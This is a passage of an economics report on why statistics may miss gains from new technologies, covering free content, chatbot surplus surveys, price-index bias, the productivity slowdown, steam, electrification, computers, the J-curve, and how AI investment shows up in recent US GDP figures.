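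Nakamura and colleagues' latest and largest figure is also the least certain. Between 2015 and 2025, free content added only 0.03 points a year to nominal growth but 0.15 points to real growth, so most of the effect comes from the assumption that its price is falling fast. They estimate that the price of AI content fell 41% a year between 2022 and 2025. Half the weight in the price index behind this estimate is on a measure of AI software, which is based on the finding that AI training datasets double in size every eight months. But doubling the training data doesn't make a chatbot twice as useful. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their results rely on strong assumptions about prices.

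### The value of chatbots

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the survey method to AI chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?* In March 2026, they asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They used the answers to estimate the average sum users would need, then multiplied it by twelve and by the number of users.

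| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year, from the mean | $116 billion | $172 billion |

(The paper also gives $2.27 for the 2025 median.) The $172 billion is about twelve times the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were forecast to spend on these tools in 2025.

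The mean is more than ten times the median because a few people put a very high value on chatbots. In the March survey, 12% refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them at $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50, or nearly half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the true value for these users might be higher than $500. But unlike the Facebook experiment, this survey was hypothetical, so people gave up no real money by refusing.

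Using the median, as *GDP-B* did for Facebook, would put the surplus in March 2026 at about $16 billion, a tenth of the published figure and close to the forecast of worldwide revenue. The mean gives the correct total if the high answers are honest, but the median is safer if they aren't.

In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen updates the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The whole increase since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly. Over the year from July 2025, the surplus rose by $67 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP, so counting it in GDP would have raised growth over that year by about 0.2 percentage points.

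### The Boskin Commission

Errors in the price indexes for ordinary purchases may leave out more growth than free services do. The most influential estimate of the total error came from the Boskin Commission, a panel of five economists led by Michael Boskin that the Senate Finance Committee appointed. In *Toward a More Accurate Measure of the Cost of Living* (1996), the commission concluded that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

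| Cause | Example | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| People switch between categories when prices change | Chicken instead of beef | 0.15 |
| People switch within a category | One variety of apple instead of another | 0.25 |
| People switch to cheaper shops | A discount store opens nearby | 0.10 |
| New products and better quality | Mobile phones | 0.60 |

The estimate was politically sensitive because Social Security pensions rise with the index, so a lower index would have meant smaller pensions. It was also less precise than it looks in the table. The first two rows came from recalculating indexes with different formulas, but the last and largest came from the panel's judgements about goods, made category by category.

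BLS has since corrected much of the bias in the first half of the table. In 1999 it adopted a formula for most categories that accounts for consumers switching between products within a category, and since 2002 it has updated the spending weights more often. Later estimates of the bias are still not much lower. Lebow and Rudd (2003), in *Measurement Error in the Consumer Price Index*, put it at about 0.9 percentage points a year, with a range of 0.3 to 1.4. Moulton (2018), in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*, put it at about 0.85. New products and quality changes, which are harder to correct for, still account for most of the error.

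The bias in real GDP is smaller than the bias in the consumer price index because BEA's Fisher formula already allows for people switching between categories, and because consumption is only about two-thirds of GDP. If only the last two rows of the table still apply and the rest of GDP has no error, the bias reduces measured GDP growth by 0.7 × ⅔, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

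Real GDP grew 6.8-fold between 1960 and 2025. With an extra half point of growth a year, it would have grown about 9.4-fold. That is a large correction, but nowhere near Wentworth's "factor of hundreds". For 200-fold growth, statisticians would have had to miss about five points a year for 65 years. Even if everything people buy had the error Nordhaus found for light, 3.5 to 4 points a year, the total would fall short of 200-fold.

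### The slowdown after 2004

American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004 but by only 1.3% a year between 2005 and 2015. The slowdown began as smartphones, social media and online video were spreading, so some economists and technology executives suspected that productivity was still growing quickly but statisticians were failing to measure it.

A constant error can't explain a slowdown in measured growth, just as it can't hide an acceleration. Even if the Boskin Commission was right about the size of the bias, the bias would have lowered measured growth both before and after 2004. To explain the whole slowdown, the error in annual growth would have to be 1.5 percentage points larger after 2004 than before.

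Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, American output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or roughly 15% of GDP. He tested in four ways whether the statistics could have missed that much output.

He first compared 30 rich countries. Productivity slowed in 29 of them, and the slowdown was no larger in countries whose people and firms used more digital technology. It should have been larger there if unmeasured digital services were the cause.

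Then he added up published estimates of what people gain from the internet. Even the largest estimates, which value people's time online at what they could have earned, came to no more than about a third of the missing $2.7 trillion.

Syverson also found that the digital industries' true growth would have had to be several times the measured rate to account for even a modest part of the gap. If these industries produced 8% of measured GDP and another 15% went uncounted, their true output would be nearly three times what statisticians recorded.

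The last test compared gross domestic income (GDI) with GDP. If firms give away products that they pay engineers to make, the engineers' wages count as income but no sales count as output, so GDI should be higher than GDP. GDI was higher on average after 2004, but the gap had opened before productivity slowed, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

The second test looks weaker now than it did in 2017. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, found that the median American would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year and about $8,400 to give up email. At $17,500 each, search engines alone would be worth $3.5 trillion to 200 million users, more than all of Syverson's missing output. But the timing undermines this explanation, because search engines and email were already in wide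 use by 2004. Counting them would raise growth mostly in the earlier period and could make the slowdown look worse.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found the same pattern in computers and other digital equipment. Official price indexes understated how fast this equipment was getting cheaper, and for some types the error grew after 2004. But by then the United States was producing less of it, and GDP leaves out imports, so errors in the price of imported equipment largely cancel out. In a hypothetical example, an error of 10 points on equipment worth 2% of GDP would reduce measured growth by 0.2 points, while an error of 15 points on equipment worth 1% would reduce it by only 0.15. Correcting the prices raised measured growth before 2004 by more than growth afterwards, so the slowdown in labour productivity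 became larger. The other possible errors they examined, including the effects of globalisation and fracking, were small compared with the slowdown.

They treat free services separately, arguing that people who use Google or Facebook at home get more out of their own leisure time, much as a better oven improves home cooking. This makes people better off without making businesses more productive. The benefits can reasonably count as a gain in living standards, but Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf also estimated that they were too small to make up for what people lost through slower productivity growth.

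Some errors did grow. The estimates below are in percentage points of annual growth:

| Estimate by | What goes missing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and his co-authors | Gains from products that replace others | 0.48 (1996–2005) | 0.65 (2006–13) |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Free media and information | 0.04 (2001–07) | 0.07 (2010–16) |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Facebook | 0 | 0.05 to 0.11 |

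Together, these errors grew by about 0.3 points, or a fifth of the slowdown, ignoring the overlap between the last two rows. Measurement error could explain the rest only if there were another large error that nobody has found and that began to grow in almost every rich country at about the same time.

Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the growth GDP misses by leaving out free content rose from 0.09 percentage points a year before 2022 to 0.22 afterwards, so official figures could be missing an acceleration of about 0.13 points from this source. That is less than an ordinary revision to a single quarter's GDP. Korinek and McKelvey expect that AI could cause much larger errors than semiconductors or the internet did, because a shortage of people to work alongside it won't necessarily limit how much it produces.

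## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to show up in the statistics?

A technology can show up late in the statistics because firms are slow to adopt it or because of measurement error. For steam, electricity and computers, the evidence is good enough to roughly tell these causes apart. Historians know how many engines and motors firms had installed, and a machine that supplies a few percent of an industry's power can't be adding much to output, however poor the price indexes are.

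### Cotton and the Industrial Revolution

Nobody calculated British GDP during the Industrial Revolution, so every figure for the period is a later reconstruction. The older reconstructions show a jump in growth. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, cites a 1981 estimate that total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.2% a year before 1800 and by 1.3% a year from 1800 to 1830.

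Around 1980, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley separately concluded that British growth during the Industrial Revolution had been slower and more gradual than earlier writers thought. The disagreement was mainly about how much weight to give cotton. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew by about 2,200% and iron output by 350%, while most other industries grew by between 40% and 200%. But wool, linen, milling, brewing and leather together generated more income than cotton and iron.

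When one industry grows this fast, estimates of total growth depend heavily on the weight it is given. Suppose cotton output grew 23-fold over those 45 years and all other industrial output doubled. If cotton started with 3% of industrial output (an invented figure), the total would have grown 2.6-fold, or 2.2% a year. If it started with 10%, the total would have grown 4.1-fold, or 3.2% a year.

Fixed weights made the error grow over time, as with the brass in Wentworth's example. One older index of textile output kept its weights from 1801 while cotton cloth became much cheaper. The relative price of a standard piece of calico fell by about four-fifths between the early 1780s and the late 1820s, according to Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*. By 1841 cotton made up about three-quarters of the textile index but only about 40% of the value added.

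Crafts and Harley gave the slower industries weights closer to their real size. Since TFP growth is a remainder, lower output growth reduced it directly:

| Period | Older estimate of TFP growth a year | Crafts's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late eighteenth century | 0.2% (before 1800) | 0.0% (1760–80) |
| Early nineteenth century | 1.3% (1800–30) | 0.3% (1780–1831) |
| Mid-nineteenth century | 0.8% | 0.75% (1831–73) |

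The periods don't match exactly, but Crafts's figures don't show the jump after 1800. GDP growth rises in steps, from 0.6% a year to 1.7% and then 2.4%. These figures could also contain errors, because there is little evidence for many of the smaller industries.

Harley gives another reason why the cotton boom, even when correctly weighted, had a limited effect on British incomes. Britain exported much of its cloth, and it produced so much that the price fell. Between 1800 and 1850, the price of British exports relative to imports fell by nearly half, so foreign buyers received a large part of the gain. He says British consumers could, in principle, even have ended up worse off.

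Later research found that Britain already had far more industrial workers in the mid-eighteenth century than historians had assumed, so industry must have grown less by adding workers and more by raising output per worker. Crafts therefore concluded in a later paper that industrial productivity grew faster than he and others had believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. Harley reports that there is now a consensus on the main finding. Better measurement made this technological leap harder to see in total output because the earlier figures had exaggerated it.

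### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. To find out when steam began to raise growth, Crafts added two effects. The first was the increase in steam power per worker, weighted by the share of national income that steam equipment earned. The second was the resources freed for other uses as steam power became cheaper.

For the second effect, he multiplied the fall in the cost of a unit of steam power by the number of units in use. At 1900 prices, running one horsepower for a year cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. British firms were using about 9.66 million horsepower by the end of the period, so they saved £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

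He did the same for railways and steamships. The table gives steam's contribution to the annual growth of British labour productivity, in percentage points:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

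Steam contributed almost nothing to growth for 60 years after Watt's patent, and its largest contribution came 80 to 100 years after it. Nearly all of this delay was in steam's actual effect on the economy, not in how it was measured. In 1830 steam engines supplied only as much power as water wheels and made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital. Early engines burned so much coal that water power was often cheaper. The annual cost of a steam horsepower in a Lancashire mill was the same in 1830 as in 1800, then fell by about 60% by 1870 as engineers learned to build reliable high-pressure engines.

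Measurement error could hardly have hidden an earlier contribution from steam. Crafts measured steam power in horsepower, so he needed no price index to estimate how fast it grew. Income from steam engines was also only about 0.1% of national income between 1760 and 1800. Even if he had understated the growth of steam power by ten percentage points a year, correcting this would add only 0.01 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

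The estimates leave out spillovers, such as steam power making it practical to build bigger factories in bigger towns. Crafts thinks these were small before 1850, partly because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other sources of power. They may have been much larger afterwards, which would raise steam's contribution without making it come any earlier. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without a new technology, investors would have earned a normal return elsewhere. On that view, only the cost savings count, and steam's contribution between 1850 and 1870 falls from 0.41 points to 0.21, though it still peaks in that period.

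Coyle (2025), in *Measuring AI's economic impact*, accepts that the measured gains from steam and electricity were modest and came late, but thinks conventional statistics failed to reflect how much changed because of these technologies. She writes that the Victorians learned more about steam power and railways from the novels of Charles Dickens and George Eliot than from official statistics. That may well be true of how people lived, but it doesn't explain why the measured gains came late, since the railways in those novels mostly opened after 1830, when Crafts's figures begin to rise.

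### Electric motors in American factories

In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half, according to the economic historian Paul David, in David (1990). Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, give the census figures behind the following shares:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower |
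|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1914 | 39% |
| 1919 | 55% |
| 1929 | 82% |

(Other counts put the 1929 share slightly lower, including the 78% in Devine (1983).)

Productivity rose long after the first electric motors appeared. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that decade it rose by 76%, compared with 22% for the private economy as a whole and 14% for farming. The economist John Kendrick published the series behind these figures in 1961, so nobody in the 1920s could have followed the surge in the statistics.

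David and Wright give several reasons to believe the surge was real. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which would be unlikely if the surge came only from errors in a few price indexes. Factories also began to need less capital for each unit of output, after decades in which they had usually needed more, and the change was larger in industries that had electrified more. Separate figures show that trend growth in output per worker also rose, from 1.5% a year before the First World War to 5.1% in the 1920s.

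The long wait beforehand was also mostly real. Many owners had working factories built around steam or water power that weren't worth replacing. Some simply added a motor to turn the old shafts and belts. Owners gained much more from new single-storey buildings in which each machine had its own motor, but they didn't build many of these until the 1920s. Some benefits of electricity, such as better light at home, probably went unrecorded, as Nordhaus's work suggests. But only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, so statisticians could have missed little at the start.

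Crafts puts the delay for electricity at about 40 years from the first commercial power stations. Electricity was probably responsible for only part of that delay, because the American labour market also changed. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and legislation then kept it low. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. David and Wright think these changes combined with electrification to produce the productivity boom of the 1920s. If so, productivity might have risen earlier, or by less, had the labour market changed at a different time.

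### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later, Paul David wrote that observers in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, or electric generators.

Solow was writing during a long slowdown in productivity growth. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 3% a year from 1949 to 1972 and by less than half that from 1973 to 1994, according to *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005). Firms bought a great many computers during the slowdown, but growth did not recover.

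Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, later split productivity growth into its sources. Crafts reproduces their estimates, which are in percentage points a year except in the last row. "Digital equipment" here means computers, software and telecoms equipment:

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
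| From more digital equipment per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| From higher productivity in making that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| From everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Share of income earned by digital equipment | 3.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |

By these estimates, digital technology already accounted for half of productivity growth when Solow made his remark. Growth was low because other sources contributed so little. Their contribution barely changed after 1995, so digital technology accounts for the whole acceleration.

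The small share of income in the last row explains much of the early disappointment. Between 1974 and 1990, the amount of digital equipment per hour worked must have grown by about 12% a year, but its share of income was only 3.3%, so it added 0.033 × 12, or about 0.4 percentage points, to annual growth. Even so, digital technology contributed more in this period than steam ever did in Britain. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people had expected so much. He makes the same comparison with electricity in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) and again finds that the contribution of digital technology was already relatively large before 1995.

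Some of the contrast with steam comes from how each technology was measured. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, while Crafts could measure steam engines only by horsepower. He compares American price indexes with British ones, which used traditional methods, and estimates that the quality adjustment adds a little under 0.1 points to each of the two digital rows. Without it, the contribution for 1974 to 1990 would be about 0.5 points a year, still above steam's peak of 0.41.

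Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh reached a broadly similar conclusion about the acceleration. According to Anderson and Kliesen's summary, labour productivity grew 0.8 percentage points a year faster in 1995–2000 than in 1973–95. About 0.5 points came from firms buying more equipment as digital equipment got cheaper, and another quarter of a point came from higher productivity in the industries that made digital equipment.

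However, neither study has direct data on productivity in chip factories. Oliner and Sichel infer it from chip prices, reasoning that if chips are getting cheaper relative to everything else, their makers must be getting more productive. Any error in the price index becomes an error in estimated productivity. The official chip index began to fall faster early in 1997, and Anderson and Kliesen cite an official at the Bureau of Labor Statistics who thought this was probably because the agency had started using prices from catalogues and trade publications. So chip makers' share of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself, which people can see in output per hour without measuring the stock of computers.

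### The acceleration as people saw it at the time

Productivity growth picked up around 1995, but published figures did not show this for more than two years. In its 1996 report, the president's Council of Economic Advisers forecast productivity growth of 1.2% a year until 2002, which looked reasonable because the average since 1973 had been 1.4%. Anderson and Kliesen reviewed the government's figures as first published. Estimates of 1996 productivity growth released during 1996 and 1997 ranged from 0.5% to 1.5%. The first hint of an acceleration came in the third quarter of 1997, and the evidence was not clear until the middle of 1998.

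Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, thought the official figures were wrong. Firms were telling the Fed that computers were making them more productive, and profits were rising. He put little trust in total GDP and looked instead at individual industries and the corporate sector, where the data were better. In 1996 he argued that the gains were real but did not yet show in the figures, which helped him persuade his colleagues not to raise interest rates pre-emptively.

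Most forecasters took much longer to change their minds. Anderson and Kliesen (2011), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, show that the private forecasters in one regular survey waited until 2000 to raise their estimate of long-run productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5%. They had some reason to be cautious. Plosser (1999) doubted that the recent gains would last, partly because they were limited to a few sectors, and the economist Robert Gordon argued that productivity had not accelerated in nearly 90% of the economy.

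Revisions then weakened that argument. Early data had shown no acceleration in services, but by 2005 the published figures showed that trend productivity growth there had more than doubled around 1995. Statisticians get good data on services later than on factories, so growth in services is more likely to appear late.

A change of definition also helped computers show up in the statistics. Until 1999, the accounts counted firms' software purchases as intermediate inputs, like the silicon in a laptop. BEA then reclassified them as investment, which counts as final output. This raises measured growth when software spending grows faster than the rest of GDP. For example, if software is 1.5% of GDP and grows by 15% a year in real terms while everything else grows by 2%, including it adds about 0.2 points to growth.

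The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares three versions of the figures for the years just before the acceleration. In the September 1996 data, labour productivity grew by 0.89% a year between 1989 and 1995. By February 2000 the figure for the same years was 1.40%, and by June 2026 it was 1.51%. More than a third of the growth now recorded was missing from the statistics when Greenspan was arguing with his colleagues. But the upward revisions also make the later acceleration look smaller, because it starts from a higher growth rate.

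Revisions have lowered official productivity figures as well as raised them. Early figures for 1995 suggested an acceleration, but by mid-1996 BLS had cut its estimate for that year to below 1%. A 2001 revision lowered annual growth over the previous three years by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. The estimate for 1973 started at about 3%, fell sharply and later rose above its starting point. Between 1985 and 2005, revisions eventually changed the first estimate of a quarter's annualised productivity growth by about 1.8 points on average, up or down, which is larger than the acceleration people were looking for.

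The delay from errors in the data was therefore about three years for the government's figures, or five for forecasters who wanted to be sure. Businesses had been buying computers for decades before that, and for most of that time computers were too small a part of the economy to raise growth much.

### The productivity J-curve

The national accounts now include software, but they still mostly leave out the large sums that firms installing it spend on retraining staff, rewriting procedures and redesigning jobs. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this omission makes statistics understate productivity growth in the early years of a major new technology and overstate it later.

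An imaginary firm has no recorded capital and 100 workers, who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. The firm buys a cheap new software system and moves ten workers off their usual jobs for two years to reorganise the business around it. Their work creates an asset, better procedures, at a cost of $2 million in lost output. From year 3 everyone is back in their usual jobs, and the new procedures bring in an extra $500,000 a year.

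| | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Recorded output | Output including the new asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Year 1 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $10 million |
| Year 2 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $10 million |
| Year 3 | 100 | 0 | $10.5 million | $10.5 million |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% in year 1, stays flat in year 2 and jumps by 17% in year 3, which looks like the letter J on a graph. The workers are equally productive throughout, but in the first two years some of them are making something that nobody counts.

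The 17% jump is too big for two reasons. Most of it comes from workers returning to jobs whose output statisticians count. The remaining 5% is a real gain in output per worker, but it comes from an asset the firm invested in, just as it might have invested in a new machine. Statisticians don't know about the asset, so they count the extra output as growth in TFP.

For the whole economy, the error in recorded TFP growth is roughly

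understatement ≈ (unrecorded investment ÷ output × its growth) − (income from unrecorded assets ÷ output × growth of those assets)

Statisticians miss some investment, which is part of output, and the assets it creates, which are part of capital. Suppose this unrecorded investment is 2% of output and growing by 20% a year, while the assets earn 1% of output and are growing by 10%. The missing output lowers recorded TFP growth by 0.4 points and the missing capital raises it by 0.1, so recorded growth is 0.3 points too low. Later, the investment might be 3% of output and growing by only 2%, while the assets earn 4% and are growing by 6%. Recorded growth is then about 0.2 points too high.

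Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the unrecorded assets that go with computer hardware and software would put the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figure. Most of this comes from software. In conference slides, Syverson (2022) put the difference in 2016 at 12.4% for software alone and 3.7% for hardware. He thinks the early phase is over for hardware, so official figures have lately been overstating growth, but says only that it might be over for software.

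The 12.4% gap built up over half a century, at about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is too little to explain Solow's paradox.

The estimate also depends on the value of assets that nobody records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that value from how much more stock market investors pay for firms with more of a given kind of capital. But investors also pay more for firms that face little competition, or when they are too optimistic about technology. If software-heavy firms have high share prices for those reasons, the method counts monopoly profits or a bubble as productive assets.

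If the firm's new procedures had turned out to be useless, its output in year 3 would have returned to $10 million, and statisticians would have been right to count nothing for the two years of work. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI in the workplace, similarly argues that a firm without the right mix of people will fail to benefit from AI however anyone measures the benefit, though it accepts that conventional measures may miss better quality or less mental strain. A dip in recorded productivity could therefore be the start of a J-curve or a sign that the money was wasted, and the two look the same until any gains arrive.

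## Is AI visible in GDP so far?

Firms have to build data centres before they can sell much AI, so AI entered GDP first as investment. By 2026 that investment was large enough to move the quarterly growth figures. Any effect of AI on what other industries produce is much harder to find, though most people mean this effect when they ask whether AI is visible in GDP.

### Where AI enters the accounts

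The national accounts have no line for AI. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, follow the spending through the ordinary categories:

| Transaction | Category | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company builds a data centre in Virginia | Investment in structures | Adds the building's cost |
| It fills the building with servers from Mexico | Investment in equipment, minus imports | Close to zero |
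| OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model | Investment in research and development | Adds the rent |
| A household subscribes to ChatGPT | Consumption | Adds the subscription |
| A foreign firm rents computing from Google's American data centres | Exports | Adds the rent |
| A car maker subscribes to ChatGPT for its staff | Intermediate input | None, unless the firm produces more or better cars |

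Economists disagree about how much of the total falls in the last row. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that most computing and AI services currently go straight to final users, because few ordinary firms use AI heavily. Korinek and McKelvey say that most AI production is an intermediate good. Nobody has data on the split. The share in the last row also depends on how much computing AI companies use to train models, since that counts as investment.

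Even AI investment is hard to isolate. The official category for computers includes ordinary office machines, and company accounts don't help much because the big technology firms also build other things. Only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025 was servers and networking gear, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026).

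### Investment before and after imports

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $6 billion on foreign servers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. Counting only the investment would overstate the contribution to GDP by a factor of 2.5.

In 2025, many people counted technology investment towards GDP growth without subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that investment in information-processing equipment and software added more than one percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter. Subtracting technology imports reduces this to almost 0.3 points. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the nine months, net technology investment accounted for about a fifth of GDP growth. The investment bank Evercore ISI reached a similar result for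 the first half of the year, and found that the share would have been 70% without subtracting imports.

The average of the three net figures is a little under 0.4 points, the same as the contribution Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) gives for all of 2025. Each of these estimates either counts every purchase of software or office computers as part of the AI boom or uses a rule of thumb to separate out the AI-related ones. BEA has also revised the GDP figures since Carpinelli and colleagues wrote. They reported growth of −0.6% for the first quarter of 2025, but the chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) now shows 0.1%.

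Subtracting all the imports may remove some income that Americans earned. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Taiwan, so if a server arrives from Mexico at a price that includes Nvidia's profit, the import figure includes that profit too. GDP is still correct if the accounts record Nvidia's design work as an export, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may miss some of it.

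The same pattern continued in 2026 on a larger scale. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a post on a partisan blog, breaks BEA's latest estimate for the third quarter into these contributions:

| Component | Percentage points of annualised growth |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.78 |
| Fixed investment | 2.10 |
| Change in inventories | 1.64 |
| Government purchases | 0.97 |
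| Net exports | −3.21 |
| GDP | 4.3 |

Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the quarter, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while housing investment fell. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to growth over the previous three quarters, without subtracting imports. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports that analysts at the firm Euler calculated that imports of AI equipment reduced third-quarter growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

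Kommersant concludes that AI is slowing the American economy. This is the mistake illustrated earlier by the imported server, which also counts as investment, or as inventory if it is still in a warehouse. The two estimates also cover different periods and different lists of goods, so subtracting one from the other would not give AI's net contribution.

Soto and colleagues estimate the net contribution by adding up the growth contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers. Some imported computers go to households, so they scale the import figure down using the share of capital goods in trade. They find that these categories contributed meaningfully to growth between the start of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but that the net effect varied considerably from quarter to quarter and was small when imports rose sharply.

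None of these calculations estimates what would have happened without the boom. Builders and electricians who work on data centres can't work on offices at the same time. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that investment in other structures has fallen since the start of 2025, and that real spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years. To the extent that AI caused this, it has contributed less to growth than the net figures suggest.

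Once the data centres are running, GDP includes what they sell. Carpinelli and colleagues give the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that costs about $4.5 million to install. Cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent out a similar rack, and running it costs only about $0.2 million. They conclude that services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them did. But that assumes customers rent every rack all year at the quoted price. And if the customers are firms that use the computing as an input, GDP rises only if the computing helps them produce more.

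### Productivity

Building a data centre raises GDP whether or not anyone finds a good use for it, so economists look at productivity to find out whether AI is helping people produce more.

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argued early in 2026 that gains from AI had become visible, because American labour productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. That spring, after a large upward revision, Imas also concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in studies of individual workers were appearing in the national figures. He had previously written that they were not yet appearing there.

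The figures since then don't show a further acceleration. Productivity outside farming grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The latest year was no better than this average, and the 2.7% that impressed Brynjolfsson is only half a point above it. Almost three years of the period since 2019 also came before ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

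Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

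Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, with output up 3.7% and hours worked up 0.1%. That figure will probably rise, because BLS published it before BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter. But a single quarter's figure is unreliable evidence of an acceleration, as the revisions of the 1990s showed. BLS first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%.

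Output can also rise faster than hours because firms are working their staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of total factor productivity (TFP), developed by the economist John Fernald, that tries to remove this effect. Nobody observes effort directly, so the method relies on hours per worker. A firm that needs more output quickly tends to lengthen shifts, push its staff harder and run its machines for longer at the same time, so longer hours are a sign that it is using both staff and machines more intensively.

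In the third quarter of 2026, output grew by 3.7% and hours by 0.1%. If the capital stock grew by 3% and earns a third of income, ordinary TFP growth was 3.7 − 3/3 − (⅔ × 0.1), or about 2.6%. If firms also used their workers and machines 1% more intensively, TFP growth adjusted for that was 1.6%. Filling data centres with chips raises output per hour by giving the economy more equipment, even if AI makes nobody better at their job. In *The AI Moment?* (Daly, February 2026), San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly called AI's effect on productivity uncertain and argued for watching early indicators from businesses as well as the official data.

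If AI were driving the pickup, productivity should also be speeding up most in the industries where people can use AI most. Soto and colleagues divide the economy into three groups by exposure to AI. Information, finance, and professional and business services are the most exposed, and construction, utilities, hospitality and transport the least. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, but it did before chatbots too, and the gap has been fairly steady. This comparison could miss gains from AI, because statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, adjusted with a price index. If AI lowered a consulting firm's prices and the index missed the drop, the firm would look no more productive.

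In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, which may explain why its effect on GDP is hard to see. The executives believed AI was making their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived. A programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't make the firm 10% more productive if the code then waits for someone to review it.

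### AI as an economy of its own

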